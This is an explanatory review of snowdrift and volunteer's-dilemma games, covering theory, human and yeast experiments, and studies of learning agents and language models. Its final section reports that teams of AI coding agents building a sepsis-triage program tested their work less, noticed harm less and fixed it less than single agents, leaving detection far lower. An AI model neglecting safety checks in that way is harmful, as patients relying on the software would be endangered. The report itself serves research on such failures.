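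In the snowdrift game, a shared reward is less powerful than these results suggest. If a failed effort costs c/k, cooperators share the cost and the reward in the same way, so paying out R has the same effect as reducing c to c − R. The tipping point then disappears only when the reward covers the whole cost. If a failed effort costs c/m, a lone shoveller keeps all of R and loses only c/m, so a smaller reward can remove the tipping point. For the five drivers with m = 2, a reward of 0.10 lowers the tipping point from 0.10 to 0.06 and raises the coexistence point from 0.55 to 0.59. A reward of 0.35 removes the tipping point, and 71% of the population then cooperates. But for everybody to cooperate, R must exceed c, because the last cooperator to join receives R/n and takes on c/n. The pool must also pay out in every group that has a cooperator, whereas a fine costs nothing once everyone complies.

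Rewards can also come from the players. In *Pool-rewarding in N-person snowdrift game* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2022), some individuals contribute to a pool that gives cooperators an additional benefit. Like punishers, these rewarders face free riding, because other cooperators can enjoy the benefit without contributing. In a well-mixed population, a more productive reward pool makes it easier for the shares of the strategies to cycle indefinitely. A higher return from the snowdrift game itself moves the population from such a cycle to a fixed state.

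Mao and colleagues also find that defectors indirectly protect rewarders, probably by exploiting the cooperators who don't contribute to the pool and would otherwise replace the rewarders.

### Staying out

Players may also be free not to take part. A player who takes a small but certain payoff instead of playing is called a loner. Suppose a driver can turn round and take a detour worth σ to him, while those who remain play the snowdrift game among themselves. Nobody has to give up any payoff to enforce anything, but the loner loses his chance of b.

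Rare loners can spread in a mixed population only if σ exceeds the average payoff at the coexistence point. For five drivers, this payoff is 0.60 when m = 1 and 0.76 when m = 2. If everybody takes the detour, a driver who returns to the road is alone there. With m = 1, he gets 0.4 by shovelling, so cooperation can restart if σ is below 0.4. When σ is between 0.4 and 0.6, the mixed population and the all-detour population are both stable, so drivers can keep taking the detour even though sharing the road would give them a higher payoff.

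In a well-mixed population playing the two-player game, likewise, either cooperators and defectors coexist or loners take over. On a square lattice, all three types can coexist, and the presence of loners raises cooperation.

With a threshold of 2, universal defection is no longer stable once drivers can stay out, because loners get σ and defectors get 0 when nobody shovels. But everyone staying out is stable for any positive σ, because a driver who returns alone gets −0.3 if he shovels and 0 if he waits. Staying out guarantees each driver σ instead of nothing, but a lone shoveller still needs a second one to clear the road.

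## What people and microbes do in snowdrift experiments

Weesie and Franzen tested the n-player payoffs on students by post. A finished job was worth b = 100 points to each member of a group and cost c = 40 or 80 points. Groups had two, four or eight members. The volunteers either split the cost, as in the snowdrift game, or each paid all of it, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Each student faced only one of the 12 resulting conditions.

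Weesie and Franzen sent questionnaires to 850 randomly chosen students at the University of Berne. The students chose whether to volunteer, guessed how many of their co-players would, and worked out what everybody would earn if the guess was right. Of the 489 who replied, 465 answered all the control questions correctly. The table compares the share who volunteered with the share expected at the equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy.

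| Total cost c | Group size n | Full cost each: observed | Full cost each: equilibrium | Shared cost: observed | Shared cost: equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 80 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

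Sharing the cost raised volunteering in five of the six comparisons. In Weesie and Franzen's final statistical model, cost sharing roughly doubled the odds of volunteering, while the higher cost cut them by about 40%. Both effects were in the predicted direction. Students in pairs also volunteered more than students in larger groups, but the model fit the data adequately without distinguishing groups of four from groups of eight.

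The exact predictions were poor, even after Weesie and Franzen allowed for risk aversion, which makes volunteering more attractive because a volunteer is sure of at least b − c. Most of the large errors were underestimates of volunteering. When the job was expensive or the group had eight members, students usually volunteered more often than predicted, and in groups of eight sharing a cost of 80 they volunteered at almost five times the equilibrium rate.

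In those groups, 29% of students volunteered, so there was only a 9% chance that none of a student's seven groupmates would volunteer. Volunteering therefore added about 9 points to a student's expected benefit, but a volunteer's expected share of the cost was about 32 points. A student who cared only about points would not have volunteered.

Extra volunteers change the result for the group. Weesie and Franzen calculated the provision probability in each condition from the individual rates:

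| Total cost c | Group size n | Full cost each: from observed rates | Full cost each: equilibrium | Shared cost: from observed rates | Shared cost: equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 80 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.39 |

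At the equilibrium, provision falls with group size in all four conditions. Observed provision was higher in groups of eight than in pairs in three conditions, and about the same in the fourth. The savings in total cost that Amir and colleagues study can't explain this, because the total cost here was fixed.

No group actually played, so group success has to be calculated from individual rates. The formula 1 − (1 − x)^n is right for strangers who choose once and independently, but it magnifies sampling error. For groups of eight sharing a cost of 40, the 22% rate comes from 37 students. Its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 35%, which corresponds to a provision probability of about 0.51 to 0.97.

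The payment is another weakness. Weesie and Franzen told the students that 100 points were worth 10 Swiss francs and that they would match the questionnaires at random, but to save work they sent everybody 10 francs. If the students believed the instructions, this did not affect their choices. The 361 students who never replied may matter more. Filling in a questionnaire for a stranger is a small act of volunteering, so the sample may overrepresent helpful people. That could inflate all the rates, though it is less likely to explain the differences between conditions.

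### Do larger groups fail more often?

Later experiments paid people according to their choices, but most used the volunteer's dilemma, so they test the effect of group size without cost sharing. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play it once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. If at least one person volunteered, everyone in the group received 10 euros, and each volunteer paid 5 or 8 euros.

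| Group size | Cost €5: observed | Cost €5: equilibrium | Cost €8: observed | Cost €8: equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 39 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.006 |
| About 100 | 0.21 | 0.007 | 0.18 | 0.002 |

The rates don't fall steadily with group size, and the higher cost made a significant difference only in groups of three, where 67% of groups had a volunteer at the low cost and 41% at the high one. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, though there was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost. In the group of 103, about 22 people paid 5 euros each to volunteer when one volunteer would have been enough, but the group still earned 90% of what it would have earned with only one.

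Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found a different result for individuals. They tested groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but groups without any volunteer became rarer. Each participant made 20 decisions and so had a chance to learn, unlike Kopányi-Peuker's participants.

Goeree and colleagues explain the result with a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose the better option more often than the worse one but sometimes make mistakes. In the usual version, the odds of volunteering are e^(λ × gain), where the gain is what a player expects to win by volunteering and λ measures how precisely players respond to it. At λ = 0 everyone volunteers with probability 1/2, and as λ grows the prediction approaches the ordinary equilibrium. Players also expect each other's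 mistakes, so the probability of volunteering, x, appears on both sides of the equation.

*Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, a reanalysis of the same data, estimates λ at about 11. The fitted rates, and the provision probabilities that follow from them, compare with the ordinary equilibrium as follows:

| Group size | Ordinary equilibrium: x | Ordinary equilibrium: provision | With mistakes: x | With mistakes: provision |
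|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Mistakes pull the volunteering rate towards one half, which lowers it in a pair and raises it in a large group. In a very large group, somebody else almost certainly volunteers, so volunteering only wastes its cost, 0.2 in this experiment. With λ = 11, players still volunteer about 10% of the time, however large the group. In the ordinary equilibrium, x shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But if x stays above a fixed minimum, even a low one, failure becomes less and less likely as the group grows.

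Mistakes don't fully explain the results, because individual players differed in how often they volunteered by more than the model allows. Some people seem to volunteer whatever the others do. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, designed an experiment to count them. One member of each group missed out on a 10-dollar bonus, and any of the others could give up 1 or 4 dollars to help. Only the first volunteer paid, and a random draw settled ties, which resembles the lottery version of cost sharing. People who prefer that somebody else pays should wait until the last moment. Between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible moment, depending on the cost and on whether donors received public recognition. Between 17% and 42% would not help even when nobody else could.

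A minority of this kind can account for Kopányi-Peuker's results. Suppose 20% of people always volunteer and everybody else maximises their own earnings. In a group of 15, the chance that none of the other 14 volunteers is at most 0.8^14, or 4%, so the earnings maximisers should not pay even 5 euros. The overall rate then stays at 20% in every larger group. In a group of three at the low cost, the earnings maximisers still have a reason to volunteer sometimes, which raises the overall rate to the equilibrium value of 29%. The observed rates were 31%, 20%, 23% and 21%. At the high cost, the same assumption predicts 20% for every group size, and the observed rates were 20%, 11%, 23% and 18%. The 20% was chosen to fit the data, so this is not an independent test. Volunteers also agreed more strongly that they wanted to secure their own earnings than that they wanted to make everybody better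 off, which counts against a purely altruistic explanation.

In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) reaches a similar explanation from a game played over time. A "victim" started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander paid 4 points to stop the loss. Bystanders stated in advance how long they would wait for somebody else to act. The share who chose to help at once was 61% with one bystander, 18% with two and 11% with four. The share who would never help rose from 25% to 29% and then 35%. Victims still received help more often in larger groups, in 75%, 93% and 98% of cases.

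About 30% of the bystanders never helped, and a victim was left alone only if everyone in the group was one of them. This can easily happen with one bystander but hardly ever happens with four. The standard model doesn't predict this drop because it assumes that all bystanders have the same preferences.

*When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) turns the idea into a rule of thumb. If most people are willing to do the right thing, a lone person is more likely to do it than a group, because group members wait for each other. If most people are unwilling, a group is more likely to do it, because it is more likely to include someone willing. The results with the victims don't follow this rule, since 75% of lone bystanders helped and groups still did better. This is probably because the bystanders could wait and then act, whereas a player in a one-shot game who leaves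 it to others can't act later.

When volunteering meant doing real work instead of giving up money, group size made little difference. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people on a German online labour market to rate comments for hate speech. They then offered each worker a second, voluntary round of 30 comments. If at least one member of the team did it, the whole team received a bonus of 0.90 euros. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered in teams of 3, 30 and 300. In a team of 300, that meant about 150 volunteers when one was enough.

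The workers had noticed the team size, since 93% could recall it afterwards. When Hillenbrand and colleagues told other workers that the ratings served no purpose beyond the bonus, team size did have a significant effect. People who think a job is worth doing apparently consider less often whether somebody else will do it. Workers who expected others to volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, even though the payoffs gave them less reason to.

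The effect of group size on individual volunteering varies across these experiments, but its effect on group success is largely consistent. In most of them, individuals volunteer less as the first few members are added. Volunteering then levels off between four and fifteen members in the experiments by Weesie and Franzen and by Kopányi-Peuker. None of the experiments found that larger groups failed more often overall, so the prediction that provision falls with group size is the weakest part of the one-cooperator model when people play it. Only one experiment supports the prediction that sharing the cost brings out more volunteers.

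### Snowdrift against the prisoner's dilemma

Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007), in *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, directly compared the two-player snowdrift game and prisoner's dilemma in repeated rather than one-shot play. They paired 96 students at the University of Lausanne and had each pair play 12 rounds of one of the games, without telling them which round would be the last. They set b to 300 and c to 200 in the snowdrift game, and b to 400 and c to 100 in the prisoner's dilemma, so that both games had the same average payoff across the four possible outcomes.

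Students cooperated in 48% of their choices in the snowdrift game and 29% in the prisoner's dilemma, although cooperation cost twice as much in the snowdrift game. The 48% is close to the equilibrium value for a single round, which is (b − c)/(b − c/2) = 0.5. Students who chose at random would also cooperate half the time, so the match is weak evidence that they played the equilibrium. Values of b and c that moved the equilibrium away from 0.5 would have separated the two explanations.

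The payoffs suggest that the pairs did not coordinate much. A pair earns 400 whenever at least one player cooperates, and nothing otherwise. The students averaged about 145 each per round, so at least one player must have cooperated in about 73% of rounds. Two people who each cooperated independently 48% of the time would reach the same rate. Players who took turns cooperating would have averaged 200 each per round, earning 100 in one round and 300 in the next.

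The prizes may have influenced how much people cooperated. Only the four highest earners in each game won money, from 10 to 40 Swiss francs, which rewards beating the other pairs and may encourage risks. Kümmerli and colleagues argue that a different reward scheme would have changed cooperation equally in both games, so the difference between them would have remained. Women cooperated more than men in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the snowdrift game.

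### Games that need several volunteers

Experiments have also raised the number of volunteers a group needs. Kopányi-Peuker's review of earlier work describes a 1993 study by Murnighan, Kim and Metzger, in which people said more often that they would volunteer as the required number rose and group size stayed fixed. That agrees with the theory, in which the coexistence point moves up with the threshold m. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and nobody was paid for their answers.

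Kawagoe, Matsubae and Takizawa (2015), in *Quantal Response Equilibria in a Generalized Volunteer's Dilemma and Step-level Public Goods*, combine the volunteer's dilemma with a threshold public goods game and work out all the equilibria. They find that a quantal response equilibrium explains laboratory data better. Mistakes should matter more in this game than in the one-volunteer game, since a player who wrongly expects a partner can lose his contribution and get nothing in return.

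In both of the games they combine, each contributor bears a full cost. Data from such games therefore can't test the threshold snowdrift game's most distinctive prediction, that cooperation can persist at a total cost above b when m or more cooperators share it. Results from one-volunteer games also don't carry over easily to higher thresholds. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that people who are eager to help can overcome free-riding unless the task requires widespread participation. If 20% of people always help and nobody else does, a group of 15 fails 4% of the time when m = 1 but about 84% of the time when m = 5.

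### Yeast that share their sugar

The best-known biological test uses baker's yeast growing on sucrose (table sugar), which yeast can break into glucose and fructose with an enzyme called invertase. Making the enzyme slows a cell's growth, and according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, the cell captures only about 1% of the glucose and fructose it releases. The rest diffuses away, and any nearby cell can use it.

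Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, grew invertase producers together with a strain that makes none. They made the second strain by removing the invertase gene, according to the review *Bottom-Up Approaches to Synthetic Cooperation in Microbial Communities*. The producers could not make the nutrient histidine, so the researchers could adjust the producers' growth by changing the histidine supply.

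In well-mixed cultures, whichever strain was rare outgrew the common one, which indicates a coexistence point. In most conditions, the cultures converged to a stable mixture of both strains. Gore and colleagues could change the outcome by altering the cost of cooperation or the amount of glucose in the medium.

They attribute the coexistence to nonlinear benefits, meaning that growth does not rise in proportion to sugar. In a made-up example where f is the share of producers, a producer has 0.01 + 0.99f units of sugar and a non-producer has 0.99f. If growth were proportional to sugar, the extra 0.01 units from a producer's own enzyme would raise its growth by the same amount at every f. The same strain would then always win, depending on whether that gain was larger or smaller than the growth lost by making the enzyme.

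Now suppose that growth equals the square root of the sugar. When producers are extremely rare, a producer grows at 0.1, before subtracting the growth it loses by making the enzyme, and a non-producer hardly grows at all. When nearly all cells are producers, the same 0.01 units of sugar add only 0.005 to growth, because every cell is already well fed. If making the enzyme reduces growth by 0.01, producers grow faster than non-producers when they make up less than about 25% of the cells and slower when they make up more, so the two strains coexist at about that share. Producers take over if the reduction is below 0.005 and die out if it is above 0.1. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* lists the same three possibilities for the real system, depending on how much making invertase reduces growth and on the share of sugar that a producer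 captures.

Wild yeast is more flexible. Its cells stop making invertase when glucose is plentiful, so they cooperate only when they compete against non-producers. Gore and colleagues call this the optimal strategy for a snowdrift game. It is like a driver shoveling only if nobody else does.

The payoffs in the yeast game have the same order as in the snowdrift game, but the details differ. Each producer bears the full cost of its own enzyme, however many others make it, instead of sharing a fixed cost. Benefits are also unequal. In a well-mixed flask, all cells draw on one pool of sugar, so the whole population is a single group. When the whole population is one group in the n-player snowdrift game, cooperation dies out under imitation. Yeast producers survive because they keep 1% of the sugar for themselves, a benefit that the snowdrift payoffs don't include.

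*Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* raises an objection based on this private share. Producers that keep 1% of the glucose grow much better on pure sucrose than non-producers do when each strain is rare, so the two strains have different intrinsic growth rates. On this view, coexistence is surprising only to someone who has already labelled invertase a public good and so expects the producers to lose. This is a fair criticism of the label, but it doesn't invalidate the measurements, and the two-player snowdrift game describes the advantage of being rare.

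Yeast also differs from the snowdrift game, in which universal cooperation gives the highest average payoff. In *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found that a yeast population can do best with some non-producers in it. In that respect yeast is closer to the volunteer's dilemma.

*Games microbes play*, the abstract of a talk on the yeast experiments, reports that spatial structure always helped the producers, contrary to Hauert and Doebeli's lattice simulations. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of a lattice depends on how strategies spread, and dividing cells need not spread them by the rule used in those simulations.

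Population density also matters, although the basic models leave it out. In *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, some cells of another yeast form clusters that sink quickly, and single cells attach to these clusters and sink with them without using resources to form them. The single cells do well in dense cultures, where they often meet clusters, and poorly in sparse ones. Two cultures with the same share of cooperators can therefore develop differently, whereas in replicator dynamics with fixed payoffs and a fixed group size, that share alone determines what happens next.

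## Snowdrift games played by AI agents

Researchers have also given such games to AI agents. Some agents learn by trial and error, and others are language models that read the rules as text and reply with a choice. Some two-player tests use true snowdrift payoffs. In the group tests described below, each cooperator bears its own cost, so they don't test what happens when a group of AI agents splits a fixed cost.

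### Learning agents and the lever

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that have earned it more reward. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, tested such agents on a task called the Escape Room. Each of n agents can stay at the start, go to a lever or go to a door, and loses 1 for each move. If at least m agents pull the lever, the door opens, each agent at the door gets a net 10 and the game ends. The group's total reward is highest, at 10(n − m) − m, when exactly m agents go to the lever and the rest go to the door. That total is 9 for two agents with m = 1, and 8 for three agents with m = 2.

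In the Escape Room, as in the threshold snowdrift game, the job needs m workers and benefits those who don't work. But each agent at the lever loses the full 1 however many others pull it and never gets the 10, whereas a driver who shovels also gets home. The agent who completes the crew of m ends up with −1 and would have had 0 by staying put. Pulling the lever is therefore never a best reply, and the only equilibrium in a single round is that nobody moves. In this respect the Escape Room is closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the snowdrift game.

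As expected from these payoffs, independent learners, which optimized only their own rewards, stayed at the start or went to a door that nobody had opened. The group's total reward was therefore negative.

Yang and colleagues let each agent learn how much reward to give the others for their actions, up to 2 per gift. A gift above 1 more than covers the cost of pulling the lever. The agents play, the recipients adjust their behaviour to the gifts, and the agents play again. Each giver then adjusts its gifts to increase its own reward in the second game, minus the cost of the gifts. Over 20 runs, groups of two and three came close to the best possible totals of 9 and 8, and the method also worked with five agents and m = 3. When giving was an ordinary action for standard learners, they solved the task only sometimes. A gift benefits the giver only after the recipient has learned from it, and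 standard learners consider only the current game.

*IQ-Flow* (2023) reports results for larger groups. With five agents and m = 2, two methods of designing incentives reached the best possible total of 28. Agents without incentives did poorly in that setting and in groups of ten with m = 5.

The gifts make pulling the lever worthwhile, but a pivotal driver already gains by shovelling, so learners may not need gifts in the snowdrift game. In *Emergence of anti-coordinated patterns in snowdrift game by reinforcement learning* (2024), agents play the two-player game with their neighbours on a network. Each agent keeps a table of how well each action has worked and updates it as it plays. Patterns emerge in which neighbours take opposite actions, which are best replies to each other.

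### Language models in pairs

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) ran the two-player snowdrift game with LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. The prompt gave each agent one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. If both agents cooperated, each got 3, and if both defected, each got 0. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got 1 and the defector got 5. These are the snowdrift payoffs for b = 5 and c = 4. With these payoffs, each player cooperates with probability one third in the mixed equilibrium of a single round.

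The agents cooperated in 53% of their choices. A pair earns a total of 6 whenever at least one of them cooperates, so an average payoff of 43.4 per agent over 20 rounds implies that somebody cooperated in about 72% of rounds. At the equilibrium, that share would be 56%.

The extra cooperation probably comes from the agents' assigned personalities rather than the payoffs. The same agents cooperated in 49% of their choices in the prisoner's dilemma, although a selfish player would never cooperate in a one-round game. "Feeling" types cooperated more than "thinking" types in both games. Without personality descriptions, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 7%. Qiu removed the descriptions only in the prisoner's dilemma, so it is unclear how the model would play the snowdrift game without them.

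Qiu also placed 50 agents on networks, where each agent played two-player games with its neighbours for 20 rounds. In a regular network where each agent had four neighbours, both agents cooperated on 57% of the links. The figure was 48% with a tenth of the links rewired at random, 44% with half of them rewired, and 50% in a scale-free network. Qiu concludes that random shortcuts harm cooperation.

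In the snowdrift game, though, two linked agents earn the same total whether one or both cooperate. The payoffs imply that at least one agent cooperated on about 93% of links in the regular network and 84% in the most heavily rewired one, a smaller difference than the cooperation rates suggest. The agents did not copy successful neighbours, so these runs don't test the evolutionary predictions for networks.

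Other models might also behave differently. In the prisoner's dilemma on the same kinds of network, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 agents cooperated with each other on only 5 to 18% of links, compared with 37 to 48% for LLaMA agents.

Two newer studies use the game of chicken, whose payoffs have the same order as those of the snowdrift game. In the high-stakes scenarios of *GT-HarmBench* (2026), both models cooperated in 77% of chicken games and 47% of prisoner's dilemmas. Theory predicts more cooperation in chicken, and Kümmerli and colleagues found the same pattern in students. But mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of either game, so in most of the chicken games each model could have gained by defecting alone.

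*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests how models play when given a score for how similar the other player is to them. In chicken, almost any score made most models cooperate more, and they usually cooperated every time. In a public goods game the same scores were much less effective, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. The public goods game has more players and different payoffs, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made cooperation harder, but it is a reason not to assume that results from pairs hold for groups.

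### Group size

The closest group test is a volunteer's dilemma in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A volunteer gets 0, a non-volunteer gets 1 if someone else volunteers, and everybody gets −5 if nobody does. Adding 5 to each payoff gives b = 6 and c = 1, with no cost sharing. In the symmetric equilibrium, where every player volunteers with the same probability, that probability falls from 0.59 in groups of three to 0.18 in groups of ten.

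The experiment doesn't test that prediction, because the agents had information that players in the standard game lack. Shi and colleagues told each model what it had "announced" it would do and how many others had announced that they would volunteer. The model then chose in private. If the others do what they announced, its best reply is to volunteer only when nobody else has announced that they will. There are 2n possible situations, since the model may have announced either action and between 0 and n − 1 others may have announced that they would volunteer. In exactly half of these, whatever the group size, the best reply contradicts the model's own announcement.

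Across nine models, the average rate of broken announcements stayed between 35% and 41% in groups of 3 to 10, with no trend as groups grew. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash chose the best reply in every situation in groups of 3 to 5. Qwen3-235B never broke an announcement in groups of 3 or 4. If it had announced that it would not volunteer, it refused even when nobody else had promised to help, which lowered its payoff by 5.

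The steady average doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts less volunteering in larger groups because players can't see what the others will do. The announcements removed most of that uncertainty, but not all of it, because promises weren't binding. A model that sees exactly one other player promise to volunteer does better to stay out only if it is more than five-sixths sure that the promise will be kept, so some apparent mistakes may have been caution.

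*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 language models on 24 games, including a volunteer's dilemma. The models' behaviour scores on that game ranged from 76 for Mistral Large 3 to 90 for Gemini-3 Pro, but these scores don't measure how often the models volunteered.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) does vary group size, from 2 to 10, but in a different task. Agents decide whether to make a costly query for information that the team can use. The effect of group size depended on the model. Sol still made the query 96% of the time in groups of ten. As groups grew, Muse Spark 1.1 obtained and passed on useful information less often, and Claude Opus 4.8 moved away from revealing information directly.

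In that task the team succeeds only if every member's final action is correct, which is like a threshold equal to the group size. Ten agents who are each right 96% of the time, independently, would all be right 66% of the time, and Sol's teams succeeded in 69% of cases. A group can therefore fail often when everybody is needed, even if each member rarely fails. This follows from the arithmetic of a high threshold and doesn't show whether the agents respond to such a threshold as the theory predicts.

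### Thresholds

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five language models in a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, there is a probability p that everybody loses what they have kept. For p below 1, the game has two kinds of equilibrium: nobody pays, or the payments add up to exactly 120. The second kind exists only if p is at least one half. These equilibria correspond to universal defection and to exactly m cooperators in the threshold snowdrift game. Unlike in that game, the target is an amount of money rather than a number of people, and each player bears whatever it chooses to pay.

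When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models paid about 20 units each, an equal share of the target, at every positive risk. All but GPT-5.6 Luna also paid at zero risk, when paying could only lose them money. Strong risk aversion could explain paying at a low risk, but not at zero. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of the games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1.

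Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered sharply reduced most payments at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then paid little at a low risk and a full share at a high one. The models' steady cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they weighed the payoffs and chose the better equilibrium. They may split a target equally by default.

The theory also predicts that a player should stop contributing when the others contribute too little. Huynh and colleagues tested this by grouping each model with five scripted partners that never contributed. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 8 to 14 units before the target was out of reach and almost nothing afterwards. Some early contributions make sense while a player is still finding out what its partners will do. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 contributed another 12 and 11 units, respectively, after the target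 was out of reach.

The results also show that a group contributing exactly the target amount can fail if one member contributes less. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target of 120, usually exactly. Qwen3-235B typically contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 contributed more than necessary, so they could still reach the target with the same replacement. Likewise, a snowdrift group with exactly m cooperators falls below the threshold if one defects.

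Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs from mixed groups to calculate which model would spread if agents imitated higher earners under the Fermi rule. In a population of six, which forms a single group, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed less than its partners. At a risk of 0.9, the resulting groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 with random groups of six, imitation favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini came at a population of only seven or eight.

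This agrees with the prediction that cooperation declines under imitation when the group is the whole population. The agents did not imitate anyone, so the result tests how selection acts on measured payoffs, not how language models learn from one another.

The group always had six members and a target of 120, so the experiment can't show whether a higher threshold produces more cooperators or where a tipping point lies.

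Willis and Leibo (2026) compare group sizes in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three language models to write strategies for a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a shared-resource game, and then simulated players who copied successful strategies. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and average payoffs were low. Souza and colleagues' model also predicts that larger groups put cooperators at a disadvantage when population size is fixed. But public goods games can produce this pattern without any threshold, so it isn't specific evidence for the snowdrift model.

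### Teams of agents with a shared goal

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found what looks much like the bystander effect. They compared a single Claude agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had a safety goal and a cost goal, and could not meet both.

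With the model Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice harm, or try to fix the harm they noticed. Across the models, the single agent did 24 points better than the team in the sepsis task, but only 4 points better once the analysis controlled for these three behaviours. The link between these behaviours and the gap was weaker in the news task.

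They don't model any of this as a volunteer's dilemma or a snowdrift game. They cite the bystander experiments of Darley and Latané but define no payoffs, and checking the program has no private cost that an agent could avoid by leaving it to others. All nine agents worked towards the same goals. The coders mostly kept to their assigned parts of the job, which can leave a shared task undone even if nobody is trying to free-ride.

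The remedies resemble the snowdrift game's equilibria in which players have fixed roles. Putting one coder in charge of safety, with the power to change any file, helped more reliably than telling every coder that they were personally responsible. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification. Because the sepsis and news experiments compare only one agent with nine, they don't show whether responsibility declines gradually as a team grows or disappears as soon as the work is divided.
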